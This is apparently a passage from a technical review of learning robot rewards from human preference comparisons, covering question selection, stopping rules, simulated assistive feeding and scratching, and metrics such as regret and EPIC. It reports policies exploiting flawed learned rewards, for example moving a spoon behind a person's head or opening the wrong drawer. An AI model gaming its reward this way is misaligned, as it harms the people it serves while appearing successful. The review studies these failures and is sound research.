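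The results on human labels were worse. None of the five methods predicted the crowd annotators' comparisons well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest this is because the annotators wanted different things, while their method assumes a single user. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by collecting answers from one person at a time. Performance was also sensitive to the filter's noise settings. One of these reflects how often the user makes mistakes, which an engineer would have to guess for a new user.

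### Changing the scene as well as the motion

Some preferences can't be tested in a given scene. If there is no laptop between the robot and the user, no pair of trajectories can show whether the user minds the robot's arm passing over one. *CRED* therefore searches for an informative scene as well as an informative pair of trajectories.

For each scene it considers, the program draws candidate reward functions and keeps a varied subset. It works out the best trajectory under each one, then calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories. An outer search uses the results to choose the next scene to try, such as one with the objects on a table rearranged. The user therefore compares two trajectories that are each the best for some possible set of preferences, which is probably easier than choosing between two random movements. However, every question requires many rounds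 of trajectory planning.

*CRED* tested this with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. In the tabletop task, a robot carried coffee past fruit, electronics and other belongings. The reward *CRED* learned had a median correlation of 0.97 with the instructed reward. One baseline, which showed random trajectories in random scenes, reached 0.75. The other, which showed noisy versions of the best behaviour under the current estimate, reached 0.51. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. In a delivery task with different road surfaces, *CRED* reached 0.78, significantly higher than the random baseline's 0.57 and the noisy baseline's 0.38.

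These figures don't show how well the method learns people's own preferences, because the researchers told participants to prefer routes that avoided electronics. They then wrote the instructed reward themselves, subtracting 2 points for each waypoint over electronics, 1 point per unit of path length and 0.1 points for each waypoint over fruit or accessories. This preference is clear and stable, and the features capture it exactly, which may not be true of a person's own preferences about bites of food.

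Random scenes may also provide much of the benefit with less effort. In simulation, random trajectories in random scenes were the only alternative that performed about as well as *CRED* on the delivery task, although people found those trajectories harder to compare. For a feeding arm, an engineer could start by randomly varying the head position, the food and the objects on the table. Some foods need a tilted spoon, so varying the food would help with the case where slow bites always keep the spoon level.

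### What users notice while they answer

A comparison can be informative even when both trajectories show bad behaviour. Information gain favours pairs that score equally under the current estimate, because the program can't predict which one the user will prefer. Suppose the program has learned that a user mainly wants slow bites. It may then show them two equally fast ones that differ in how much the spoon tilts. The program learns from the answer, but to the user the robot still seems to be getting the speed wrong.

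*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that asks informative questions while showing users behaviours that visibly improve. It builds on CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), which samples behaviours from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the ones the user ranks highest. The behaviours improve, but they can look so alike that people struggle to rank them. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, samples many behaviours from the distribution, groups them into one cluster for each behaviour the user will rank, and shows the centre of each cluster.

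Fourteen people used the three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They ranked three behaviours at a time.

| Measure | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall ranking (0 is worst, 2 is best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

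Information gain came last overall, even though people found its questions about as easy as those of CMA-ES-IG. People could also press a button at any time to see the behaviour the program rated best, but apparently this didn't make up for questions that showed no progress.

The study measured people's impressions, not whether the robot had learned their preferences correctly. In simulation, the more accurate method depended on the number of features. With four features, the average match between the learned and true weights, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.93 for information gain and 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, it was 0.37 for information gain and 0.52 for CMA-ES-IG. Information gain took about six seconds to generate a question with 32 features, while CMA-ES-IG took five milliseconds.

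A reward for one person's feeding arm probably needs only a few features, so choosing questions by information gain should learn it slightly faster. But that advantage disappears if the user gives up. A reasonable compromise is to use information gain and regularly show the user the best bite so far. This matters most when the questions use real food, because the user then has to eat the fast bites too.

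### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when every remaining question's gain is less than its cost. Suppose each question costs 0.1 bits and the program can keep asking the question in the top row of the first table. The first time, the information gain is 0.53 bits. If the user picks the slow bite, the probability that they like slow bites rises to 90%, and the gain from asking again is 0.21 bits. If they pick the slow bite again, the probability rises to 98.8%. The gain from asking a third time would be only 0.03 bits, so the program stops.

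The cost is hard to choose because nobody knows how many bits a minute of a user's time is worth. The researchers set it by checking when the learned reward stopped improving for each of 100 synthetic users. They then showed that the rule stopped at a good time for 100 more. A real user's true reward isn't available, so an engineer would have to use a cost from simulation and hope that it suits that user.

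Myers and colleagues measure the value of a question in reward instead of bits. Say a robot can bring the spoon from the left or the right, and doesn't know which the user prefers. If the preferred side is worth 4 points more, guessing earns 2 of those points on average and asking earns all 4, so the question is worth 2 points. If the preferred side is worth only 0.2 points more, the question is worth 0.1 points, although a reliable answer still provides 1 bit of information. The robot asks only when the question's value exceeds a threshold.

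This rule is designed for asking questions during the task. In a driving simulation with 22 people, it asked 8.2 questions on average and never asked the same question twice in a row. A method that asked whenever it was uncertain asked 10.3, of which 8.5 were repeats. With this rule, the cars also missed people's preferred speeds by 8% instead of 15%. Because the researchers had tuned the methods in simulation to ask similar numbers of questions, the difference in repeats is more informative than the difference in totals.

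However, the calculation leaves out any questions the robot could ask later, and it assumes that the user can answer immediately, which someone with a mouthful of food can't do by voice. The calculation also requires the engineer to have trained policies in advance for the whole range of likely preferences.

### When the assumed features are wrong

Both stopping rules depend on how much the candidates still disagree, but the candidates can agree because they share the same mistake. Suppose a user cares only about whether the spoon is level, but the reward function has features only for speed and distance. The program asks the same speed question as before, and the user picks whichever spoon looks more level. If that is unrelated to speed, there is a 50% chance that their first two answers favour the same speed. When they do, the program becomes 98.8% sure of a preference that the user doesn't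 have, and stops.

With random questions, the program would still have the wrong feature list, but active selection adds other problems. It asks fewer questions, so fewer answers could contradict the reward function. It also picks pairs that differ in the features on its list, so an important feature missing from the list may hardly vary. When no reward function matches the answers exactly, the fitted one depends on which pairs the program asks about, so active selection can change what the program learns as well as how fast.

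Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the user. There is little direct evidence on how much an inaccurate model worsens results in practice. Dennler and colleagues suggest that information gain is especially sensitive to distorted features, because its lead over the other methods shrank when the features were more realistic. But information gain still recovered the true weights best on all four of those simulated tasks, and the synthetic users' preferences depended only on features available to the program. In the mini-golf study, the Gaussian process predicted people's answers better after actively selected questions than after random ones, so active selection can help when the features suit the task.

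It is sensible to choose some questions at random from a wide range of scenes and keep those answers out of training. If the learned reward predicts them poorly while the program's estimated uncertainty is low, a missing feature is a likely cause. Actively chosen pairs are a poor test because the program selected them for being hard to predict. It also helps to ask the user occasionally why they chose a bite, since an answer such as "the other one was tipping" identifies the missing feature.

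## Testing learned rewards on simulated feeding and itch scratching

Researchers have to train a policy on a learned reward to find out what behaviour it leads to. Training with a real person would mean thousands of clumsy attempts with a utensil near their face, so researchers test in simulation first, where they know the true reward and can count every spill.

### Why physical help is a demanding test

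*Transfer depends on Acquisition* describes a robot bringing a utensil to someone's mouth as a unique kind of handover, because the person receives the object with their mouth. Someone taking a cup can reach out to correct for a robot's bad aim, but a person being fed may hardly be able to move, so the robot has to make the handover easy. The paper also argues that how easy a bite is to take depends on how the robot picked up the food. A reward that scores only the approach to the mouth would miss the effect of the pickup.

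Getting the task done can conflict with treating the person well. Erickson and colleagues trained robots to lift a person's arm back onto a bed. The robots often used the thin edge of their tool, which pressed hard on the arm and greatly reduced their reward, and the best robot succeeded in only 8% of attempts. A smaller penalty for pressure would have made that behaviour score well, while a larger one might have taught the robot to leave the arm alone.

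People also differ in what they find comfortable, but the simulated people in *Assistive Gym* all share the same comfort weights. They have male or female bodies and one of three limitations: a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion. The simulator can therefore be used to test whether a robot can handle different bodies, but not different preferences.

### The two tasks and their true rewards

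In the feeding task, the robot starts with small spheres of food on the spoon. The simulator varies the angle of the person's head and moves the robot's hand by up to 5 centimetres in each direction. The robot has 200 steps, or 20 seconds, to get the food into the person's mouth. In the itch-scratching task, the robot holds a small tool and has to scratch a randomly chosen spot on the person's right arm.

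The true reward for each step of feeding has four parts:

$$r=-w_d\,\lVert x_{\text{spoon}}-x_{\text{mouth}}\rVert-w_a\,\lVert a\rVert+w_f\,F-C$$

The first part penalises the distance between the spoon and the mouth, and the second penalises large movements of the joints. $F$ depends on how much food is in the mouth and how much is on the floor. $C$ is the sum of the comfort penalties, such as those for speed, force and spilling.

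For itch scratching, a scratching term replaces $F$. The robot earns it only if the tool touches the arm close enough to the itch, the contact point has moved far enough since the last touch, and the force stays below a limit. Pressing steadily on the itch therefore earns nothing from this term. The comfort penalty has fewer terms than in feeding because there is no food. In a version of the task adapted for *DynaMITE-RL* (2024), it penalizes the speed of the robot's hand and high force near the itch with the same weights as in feeding, and any force away from the itch with a weight of 0.01.

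Erickson and colleagues trained four commercial robots on both tasks. When the simulated person held still, the best robot succeeded in 88% of feeding attempts and 54% of scratching attempts. When the person also learned to help, for example by turning their arm to expose an itch underneath it, success rose to 99% for feeding and 68% for scratching.

### From synthetic answers to a trained policy

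Tien and colleagues used these two tasks to show how badly a well-fitted reward can fail. They posted the study in 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

1. Train an expert policy on the true reward.
2. Record the expert while replacing some of its actions with random ones. The chance of a random action is 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so the recordings range from skilled to flailing.
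3. Have a synthetic user compare every pair of recordings and prefer the one with the higher true return.
4. Fit a neural network to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, and stop when the validation loss stops improving.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, which is 5,000 bites, without access to the true reward.
6. Score the new policy on the true reward, and compare it with a policy trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.

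The researchers trained on 40, 120 or 324 recordings, which make 780, 7,140 or 52,326 pairs. They tested on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings.

These conditions are generous, since a person would need 581 hours to watch both clips of all 52,326 pairs at 20 seconds a clip. The answers contain less information than their number suggests, because a synthetic user that never makes mistakes is in effect giving one ranking of 324 recordings, which contains at most about 2,240 bits. That is still far more than a single user of a feeding arm could be expected to provide.

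The researchers also gave the network all the information needed to work out the true reward. For feeding, it received 40 numbers at each step, including how much food had reached the mouth, hit the person or fallen on the floor.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

The table shows how well each learned reward predicted the test answers, and how the policies trained on it performed.

| Task | Training pairs | Held-out accuracy | Task success | True return |
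|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | −153 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | −45 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | −27 |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | −57 |
| Itch scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | −68 |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | −47 |

Policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of feeding attempts and 97% of scratching attempts, with true returns of 129 and 248. The learning algorithm could therefore readily learn both tasks. More answers helped with feeding but made almost no difference to scratching, even as accuracy rose.

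This is reward misidentification, in which a learned reward has high held-out accuracy but leads to bad behaviour when a policy is trained on it. It also happened with a simple two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The learned reward correctly predicted 96.6% of the test answers, but the arm folded up and spun instead of reaching. It succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% when trained on the true reward.

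A policy can perform badly because the learned reward is wrong or because the learning algorithm failed to find behaviour that scores well. To find out which, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on that reward and one trained on the true reward. With the largest feeding dataset, the first scored 277 and the second 124, although the second was much better at the task. If the algorithm had failed, the first policy should have scored lower than the second. It scored higher, so the fault lay in the reward. For scratching, the scores were 16.6 and 10.3.

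The opposite happened with a simulated running robot. The policy trained on a reward learned from 52,326 pairs also did badly on the true reward, but it scored only 191 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. The learned reward correctly ranked the better runner higher, but the training algorithm failed to find a policy that good. Tien and colleagues suggest that more careful training would have worked. They think the learned reward was good because the task is simple, with a true reward that depends almost entirely on forward speed.

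Anyone who trains a policy on a learned reward can run a version of this check without knowing the true reward, using just one recording of behaviour that the user likes. If the learned reward scores the new policy above that recording and the user disagrees, more training on that reward won't help.

Held-out accuracy probably didn't reveal the problem because most of the test pairs were easy to rank. If the six levels of randomness were equally common among the 60 test recordings, about 85% of the pairs compared recordings with different levels. A reward can rank most of those correctly by telling skilled movement from flailing. None of the pairs showed the strange behaviour the policy later learned.

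### How the spoon ends up behind the head

The feeding robot's worst mistake came from a small difference between two ways of measuring how close the spoon is. Let $y$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line from the front of the face to the back of the head. The mouth is at 0, positions in front of it are negative, and those behind it are positive. If we ignore the other directions, the true reward for closeness is $-\lvert y\rvert$, which is highest at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to $y$ itself.

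The two rewards are identical in front of the face. A spoon 30 centimetres away scores −30 under both, and one 5 centimetres away scores −5. The spoon approaches from the front in every successful bite, and recordings are unlikely to show it behind the head. The answers therefore gave the network almost no evidence for one reward over the other.

Behind the head, the true and learned rewards have opposite signs. A spoon 20 centimetres past the mouth scores −20 under the true reward and +20 under the learned one. If it stays there for 100 steps, it collects 2,000 points under the learned reward, while a spoon held at the mouth collects none. The learned reward correctly scored feeding above spilling, but it scored moving into and past the head higher than both.

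Tien and colleagues found this error with a saliency map, which shows how much the learned reward would change at each step if one of its inputs rose slightly. For the input that corresponds to $y$, the change stayed positive and nearly constant throughout the bite. With a correct reward, it would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth. The check takes little computation, but someone has to know which input to examine and what its curve should look like.

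A larger network can easily represent $-\lvert y\rvert$ but may not learn it. When the researchers tried networks of several sizes, larger ones steadily improved the policy only for feeding with the largest dataset. For the reaching arm, performance rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network. With the small datasets, larger networks tended to do worse.

### Inputs that have nothing to do with the preference

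A distractor is an input that the true reward doesn't use. Of the 40 inputs in the feeding task, the researchers counted 21 as distractors, including the robot's joint angles and the position of the person's head. A distractor can still help predict answers if it happens to vary with something the true reward does use.

The spinning arm shows that a distractor can dominate a learned reward even when its weight is small. The true reward doesn't depend on how fast the joints turn, but the learned reward gave joint speed a slight positive weight. In the training recordings, the joints turned slowly enough for this to make little difference. But the policy could make them turn so much faster that the reward for joint speed outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

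Removing the distractors greatly improved the reaching arm's performance, and the arm did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the main error involves the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward uses that position, so an engineer can't delete it. The researchers' list of distractors also includes the spoon's current position, but speed in the true reward is calculated from the current and previous positions, so removing it may have taken away something useful.

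For the scratching robot, the problem again came partly from inputs that belong in the reward. The true reward depends on joint movements, but only through a penalty for large ones. The network put too much weight on the movements of two joints, and the robot turned the last part of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

An engineer should therefore leave out inputs that the user can't plausibly care about, but should not expect this to be enough. It is also hard to know what a user cares about. Someone might mind the robot's elbow passing close to their face, for example, and a reward without joint angles might not be able to penalise that.

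### Wrong answers

To test the effect of mistakes, Tien and colleagues had the synthetic user make random errors according to the Bradley-Terry model. Fewer than 3% of the training answers were wrong, but the resulting policies still did worse than those trained on perfect answers. In the feeding task, the combination of mistakes and distractors was especially harmful.

More surprisingly, collecting more of these imperfect answers made the resulting policy worse. An early version of the paper suggested that the share of wrong answers had grown with the dataset, but by the researchers' own count it barely rose, from 2.7% in the medium dataset to 2.9% in the large one. The cause remains unclear. The extra answers came from the same kind of recordings, so they added mistakes without covering many new situations, but that doesn't explain why the policy got worse rather than staying the same.

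Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. An engineer who chose the reward with the highest accuracy would therefore not have gotten the best policy.

### Food that the reward can't see

*Assistive Gym*'s default inputs to the robot don't include the position of the food. Tien and colleagues trained a reward on these inputs alone, while the synthetic user still judged how much food reached the mouth. The policy moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

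A policy trained on the true reward learned to feed the person properly from the same limited inputs. A policy doesn't need information about the food if its reward changes whenever food spills, because it can learn by trial and error that holding the spoon level gets more reward. A learned reward, however, is computed only from its own inputs. If those inputs leave out the food, two bites that end with the spoon in the same place look alike, even if one of them left the food on the person's lap. The network instead relied on whatever happened to predict the answers, including one of the joint angles.

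The researchers also measured distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy creates. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its output to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The estimates in both directions added up to 4.7 when the reward's inputs included information about the food and 45.7 when they didn't, so without that information the policy moved further from the situations the user had judged.

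For a real feeding arm, the equipment that checks the result of a bite may therefore matter more than the equipment that guides the spoon. With a camera that detects fallen food, the reward could take spills into account, even if the policy never used the camera.

### Learning what counts as a scratch

Scratching remained almost impossible to learn. No policy scratched the itch even when the researchers gave the network perfect answers, all the information in the true reward and no distractors, or when they tried more data and larger networks.

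The network's inputs included the tool's current and previous positions and forces, so in principle it could have learned to detect a scratch. But none of these inputs is good or bad by itself. Movement counts only if the tool is touching the right spot, and force counts only if it is gentle and the tool is moving. The saliency map showed that each input's weight in the learned reward stayed roughly the same, whatever the situation. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learned simple patterns involving a few inputs, which held through most of each recording, instead of the combination that defined a scratch.

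They then added one more input, called "scratched", which is 1 when the robot has just made a proper scratch and 0 otherwise. Performance rose sharply, and the measure of distribution shift fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

This remedy is practical when an engineer knows which event matters, but it gives up part of the appeal of preference learning. To write the "scratched" input, someone has to decide how close, how gentle and how long a scratch must be, and the user's answers were supposed to supply those judgements. Users may also disagree about them, since a scratch that feels firm to one person may be painful to another.

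### Two attempted repairs

Since bad policies strayed from the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for this. They took the classifier that distinguishes training data from policy behaviour and subtracted its output from the learned reward at every step. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10, but none helped, and performance got worse.

The robot had learned behaviour that exploited errors in the classifier as well as in the reward. The researchers trained the classifier beforehand and didn't update it while the policy learned. It could detect the kinds of departure in its training data, but the new policy could depart in other ways. The result is evidence against using a fixed classifier, but it provides little evidence about penalties that are updated during training or that measure shift in another way.

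They also ran an exploratory trial of asking new questions as the policy learned. After training a reward and policy on the original data, they repeated these steps 50 times:

1. Record 10 trajectories from the latest policy.
2. Have the synthetic user compare each of them with all the original trajectories and with each other.
3. Continue training the reward on all the answers so far for 10 passes through the data.
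4. Continue training the policy for 100 iterations.

This should have exposed the loopholes, because the synthetic user could now reject the strange behaviour directly. By the end, the new pairs would have outnumbered the original ones by at least three to one for each of the three starting datasets. Yet test error stayed very low and the policies still performed poorly.

The trial is hard to interpret because the researchers reported it briefly in an appendix and did not investigate why it failed. Each round may have closed one loophole only for the policy to exploit another, or the rounds of training may have been too short for the policy to unlearn its early behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had found that questions about the robot's latest behaviour were essential, and Tien and colleagues still conclude that iterative questioning may help. The trial does show that asking new questions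 during training does not guarantee a good reward.

### How far these results reach

All the answers came from a synthetic user. This makes the failures more convincing in one way, because careless or inconsistent answers can't have caused them. But a person who saw a spoon moving towards the back of a head would object strongly and might say why, while a synthetic user can only pick the other clip.

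The researchers trained each policy with three random seeds but reported the main results only as averages, without showing how much the seeds varied. The 60% success rate for feeding could mean that all three policies succeeded about 60% of the time, or that two nearly always succeeded and one almost never did. The average for scratching was 1%, so all three of those policies almost always failed.

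Apart from the exploratory trial, the datasets were fixed, and nearly all the recordings came from adding random actions to one expert's behavior. Recordings generated differently might have covered the space behind the head. The researchers tried recordings from partly trained policies on the reaching arm and found no significant difference, but recordings designed to include unusual positions would be a stronger test. The study therefore shows that a standard procedure can fail badly even with plenty of data, but it can't show how often a carefully designed one would fail.

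Later work suggests that the problem also occurs in other set-ups. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built a small benchmark for the same kind of error with fixed datasets, and a remedy based on active learning. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related failure in current reward models that judge a robot from camera images and a description of the task. The failure appeared with two such models in simulation, and again on a physical robot.

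In *CriticHack*, a robot told to open the middle drawer might open a different one. These wrong-object failures became more common during training, but so did successes, and the reward model continued to score successes above failures. An engineer who checked the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success rate would therefore not have noticed the increase in wrong-object failures.

Both can rise because the training method multiplies the frequency of each outcome under the policy by the exponential of that outcome's reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts by opening the right drawer 10% of the time, the wrong drawer 10% of the time and no drawer 80% of the time, and these outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. After training, the frequencies are 57%, 21% and 23%. The robot now opens the wrong drawer about twice as often, even though the reward ranks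 all three outcomes correctly, because opening it earns a much higher reward than opening no drawer. The robot's many low-scoring attempts also make up most of the failures in the accuracy test, so the reward model looks accurate even if it scores the wrong drawer too highly.

In Tien and colleagues' study, a low success rate at least showed that something was wrong. With a feeding arm, the equivalent of the wrong drawer might be bringing food to the mouth of someone who is still chewing, which could be counted as a success. It is therefore worth counting each kind of failure separately, as well as successes.

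### Simulated people with different preferences

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, built a faster simulator with five tasks, including feeding and scratching. It gives each simulated person their own preferences about how the robot should treat them, in three respects:

- **Force:** the range of contact force they like, by default 1.5 to 3.5 newtons.
- **Speed:** the range of speeds they like for the robot's hand, by default 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second.
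- **Contacts:** a penalty each time the robot touches them again after the first touch, which discourages poking.

For force and speed, the robot gets full marks anywhere inside the preferred range. Outside it, the score is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the actual force or speed, $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ is half its width. With the default speeds, $c$ is 0.10 and $w$ is 0.04. A hand moving at 0.20 metres per second scores 0.04, and so does one that isn't moving at all. The score also drops suddenly from 1 to 0.61 at the edge of the range, which is probably sharper than a real person's change of mind.

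In *Assistive Gym*, a slower hand always loses fewer points for speed. A preferred range of speeds is more realistic and also a harder test for a learned reward. If every clip the user compares is too slow, a reward for going faster will fit their answers perfectly, and the policy may then move faster than they like. The same mistake, with position instead of speed, sent the spoon behind the head.

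Each simulated person also has a weight for how much they care about each preference. The simulator scales the weights so that the total reward available for comfort is the same for everyone. In feeding, the task itself is worth at most 4,700 points, and preferences can add up to 1,880 more. In scratching, the task and the preferences are each worth at most 1,000 points, so a robot that ignores comfort gives up half of the possible reward.

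Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people per task, with varied preferences and disabilities, to cooperate with a robot. To make the test difficult, they then trained a new robot with only the five people who cared most about speed and tested it with the other 625. The robot did significantly worse with those 625, almost entirely because it failed to adapt to their preferences. The gap shrank considerably when they trained the robot with more people or chose the training group at random.

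The robot failed even though the simulator gave it each person's preferred ranges and weights. Learning someone's reward correctly is therefore not enough, because a policy that was never trained on such preferences may be unable to satisfy them. Training a feeding arm on a wide range of comfort settings before fitting the reward to one user would be safer.

The preference settings in *Assistax* could serve as the true rewards of hundreds of different synthetic users, although *Assistax* does not learn rewards from comparisons. Its speed would also make larger studies practical. A training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes, compared with roughly 8.3 hours in *Assistive Gym*, although the researchers warn that this is not a controlled comparison. They ran 16 seeds for their main results, while Tien and colleagues ran three.

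*Assistax* gains this speed by being less realistic. It uses rigid bodies with simple shapes, and its feeding reward scores the tilt of the spoon instead of counting spilled food. Researchers could use it to test whether a learned reward captures how fast or firmly someone wants the robot to move, but it would not reproduce the failure in which the spoon reached the mouth without the food.

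## Measuring a learned reward against a known intended reward

In simulation, researchers can treat the true reward as the intended reward and measure how far a learned reward departs from it. The common measures assess different properties and can give conflicting results for the same learned reward.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | Do the learned weights have the right proportions? | Two weighted sums of the same features |
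| Correlation of returns | Do the two rewards score whole trajectories alike? | A set of trajectories |
| Policy regret | How much true return does the learned reward cost? | A policy trained on each reward |
| Relative reward | What share of the best true return does the robot still earn? | The same two policies, with positive returns |
| EPIC distance | Do the two rewards score single steps alike, apart from shaping and scale? | A set of steps |
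| DARD distance | Do they score alike the steps that the robot could really take? | A set of steps and a model of how the robot moves |
| STARC distance | How badly could the two rewards disagree about policies? | A model of how the robot moves |

### Comparing weights

If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights $\hat w$ and the true weights $w^*$:

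$$\cos(\hat w,w^*)=\frac{\hat w\cdot w^*}{\lVert\hat w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the learned and intended reward weights is 1 when the weights have the same proportions and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect it, which is sensible because size doesn't change the best policy either.

The cosine between the true and learned weights can be high even when the learned reward is dangerous. Suppose a robot's reward features are slowness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and contact force, which can reach 100 newtons. The true weights are (1, −0.05) and the learned ones are (1, 0.05), so the cosine is 0.995. A force of 100 newtons lowers the true reward by 5 points and raises the learned one by 5. Slowness adds at most 1 point, so a robot that maximizes the learned reward will press as hard as it can.

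The cosine can also be low for a harmless reward, such as one that is wrong only about laptops, if the user never has a laptop at the table. Ellis and colleagues note that distances between weights usually correlate poorly with how differently two rewards work. Rescaling the features to vary by similar amounts would fix the force example but not the laptop one. The measure also doesn't apply to neural networks, whose weights don't correspond to features.

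### Comparing returns

Researchers can compare any two reward functions by the returns they give to the same set of trajectories. Pearson's correlation is 1 when one list of returns is an increasing linear function of the other. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the returns, and equals the share of trajectory pairs that both rewards rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient similarly compares a reward function's ranking with a person's.

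Like held-out accuracy, both correlations are easy to score well on if the trajectories range from skilled feeding to flailing.

Shaping can also distort the comparison. It doesn't change the best policy, but it adds different amounts to the returns of trajectories that start in different states. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested a distance based on the correlation of returns and found it highly sensitive to the choice of data.

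### Policy regret and relative reward

Policy regret measures the damage that a learned reward does. Researchers train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both on the true reward:

$$\text{regret}=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected true return, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy trained on the learned reward. In the largest feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues, the policy trained on the true reward had a true return of 129 and the policy trained on the learned reward had −27, so the regret was about 156 points. This is an estimate, since training on the true reward may not find the best policy.

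A regret of 156 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much returns vary on the task. Relative reward, which Wilde and colleagues used, divides the true return of the behaviour chosen under the learned reward by the best true return. A score of 1 is perfect, but the ratio makes sense only when returns are positive. For the simulated reaching arm, the bad policy, which spun the arm, had a true return of −42.7 and the good one −5.6. The bad policy's relative reward is therefore 7.7, well above the supposedly perfect score. It is safer to divide the regret by the gap in true return between the best policy and a random one, which gives 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy no better than random.

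Gleave and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on regret alone. If training fails, a correct reward can look bad. A wrong reward can also look good if the test doesn't include the situations where it leads to bad choices. In their example, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The regret is zero while A is available, because the robot chooses A, as the user would. If A becomes unavailable, the robot chooses C, the user's least favourite. For a feeding arm, A, B and C could be approaches from the front, left and right, and A would become unavailable if a tray blocked the front.

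### How EPIC works

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. It works on transitions, each a single step in which the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in state $s'$.

1. Choose a set of transitions on which to compare the rewards. Gleave and colleagues call this the coverage distribution.
2. Remove any potential-based shaping from both rewards.
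3. Calculate Pearson's correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions.
4. Convert the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

To remove shaping, EPIC replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

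The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward for arriving in $s'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ from the average reward for leaving $s'$. The formula multiplies that average by $\gamma$, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes what is left.

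Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. EPIC's proofs assume that the task continues forever with discounting, so the constant can't change the best policy. But the constant can change the best policy if delivering the food ends the bite. Two rewards with an EPIC distance of zero may therefore still lead to different behaviour, unless every simulated bite has the same number of steps.

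### The same two rewards at distances of 0 and 0.71

The feeding robot's mistake about the spoon shows why the choice of transitions matters. As before, $y$ is the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward is $-\lvert y\rvert$ and the learned reward is $y$.

The two rewards are identical in front of the mouth, so they correlate perfectly there. Take two positions on each side of the mouth, at −20, −10, 10 and 20. The true rewards are −20, −10, −10 and −20, while the learned rewards are −20, −10, 10 and 20. The correlation across all four positions is 0, because the agreement in front of the mouth cancels the disagreement behind it.

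The table gives the result for other mixtures, with positions spread evenly over 30 centimetres on each side.

| Share of positions behind the mouth | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures use plain correlation, but EPIC gives the same values. When a reward depends only on position, removing the shaping just means scoring the position at the end of the step, rescaling that score and subtracting a constant.

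The recorded bites belong in the top row, where the learned reward looks perfect, but the policy trained on that reward moves the spoon behind the head, which puts it in the bottom row.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance limits policy regret. For a finite number of states and actions,

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

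where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the typical size of the true reward and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count. $K$ measures how well the chosen transitions cover the behaviour of the two best policies, one for each reward. If a policy makes some transition 100 times as often as it appears in the chosen set, $K$ is at least 100.

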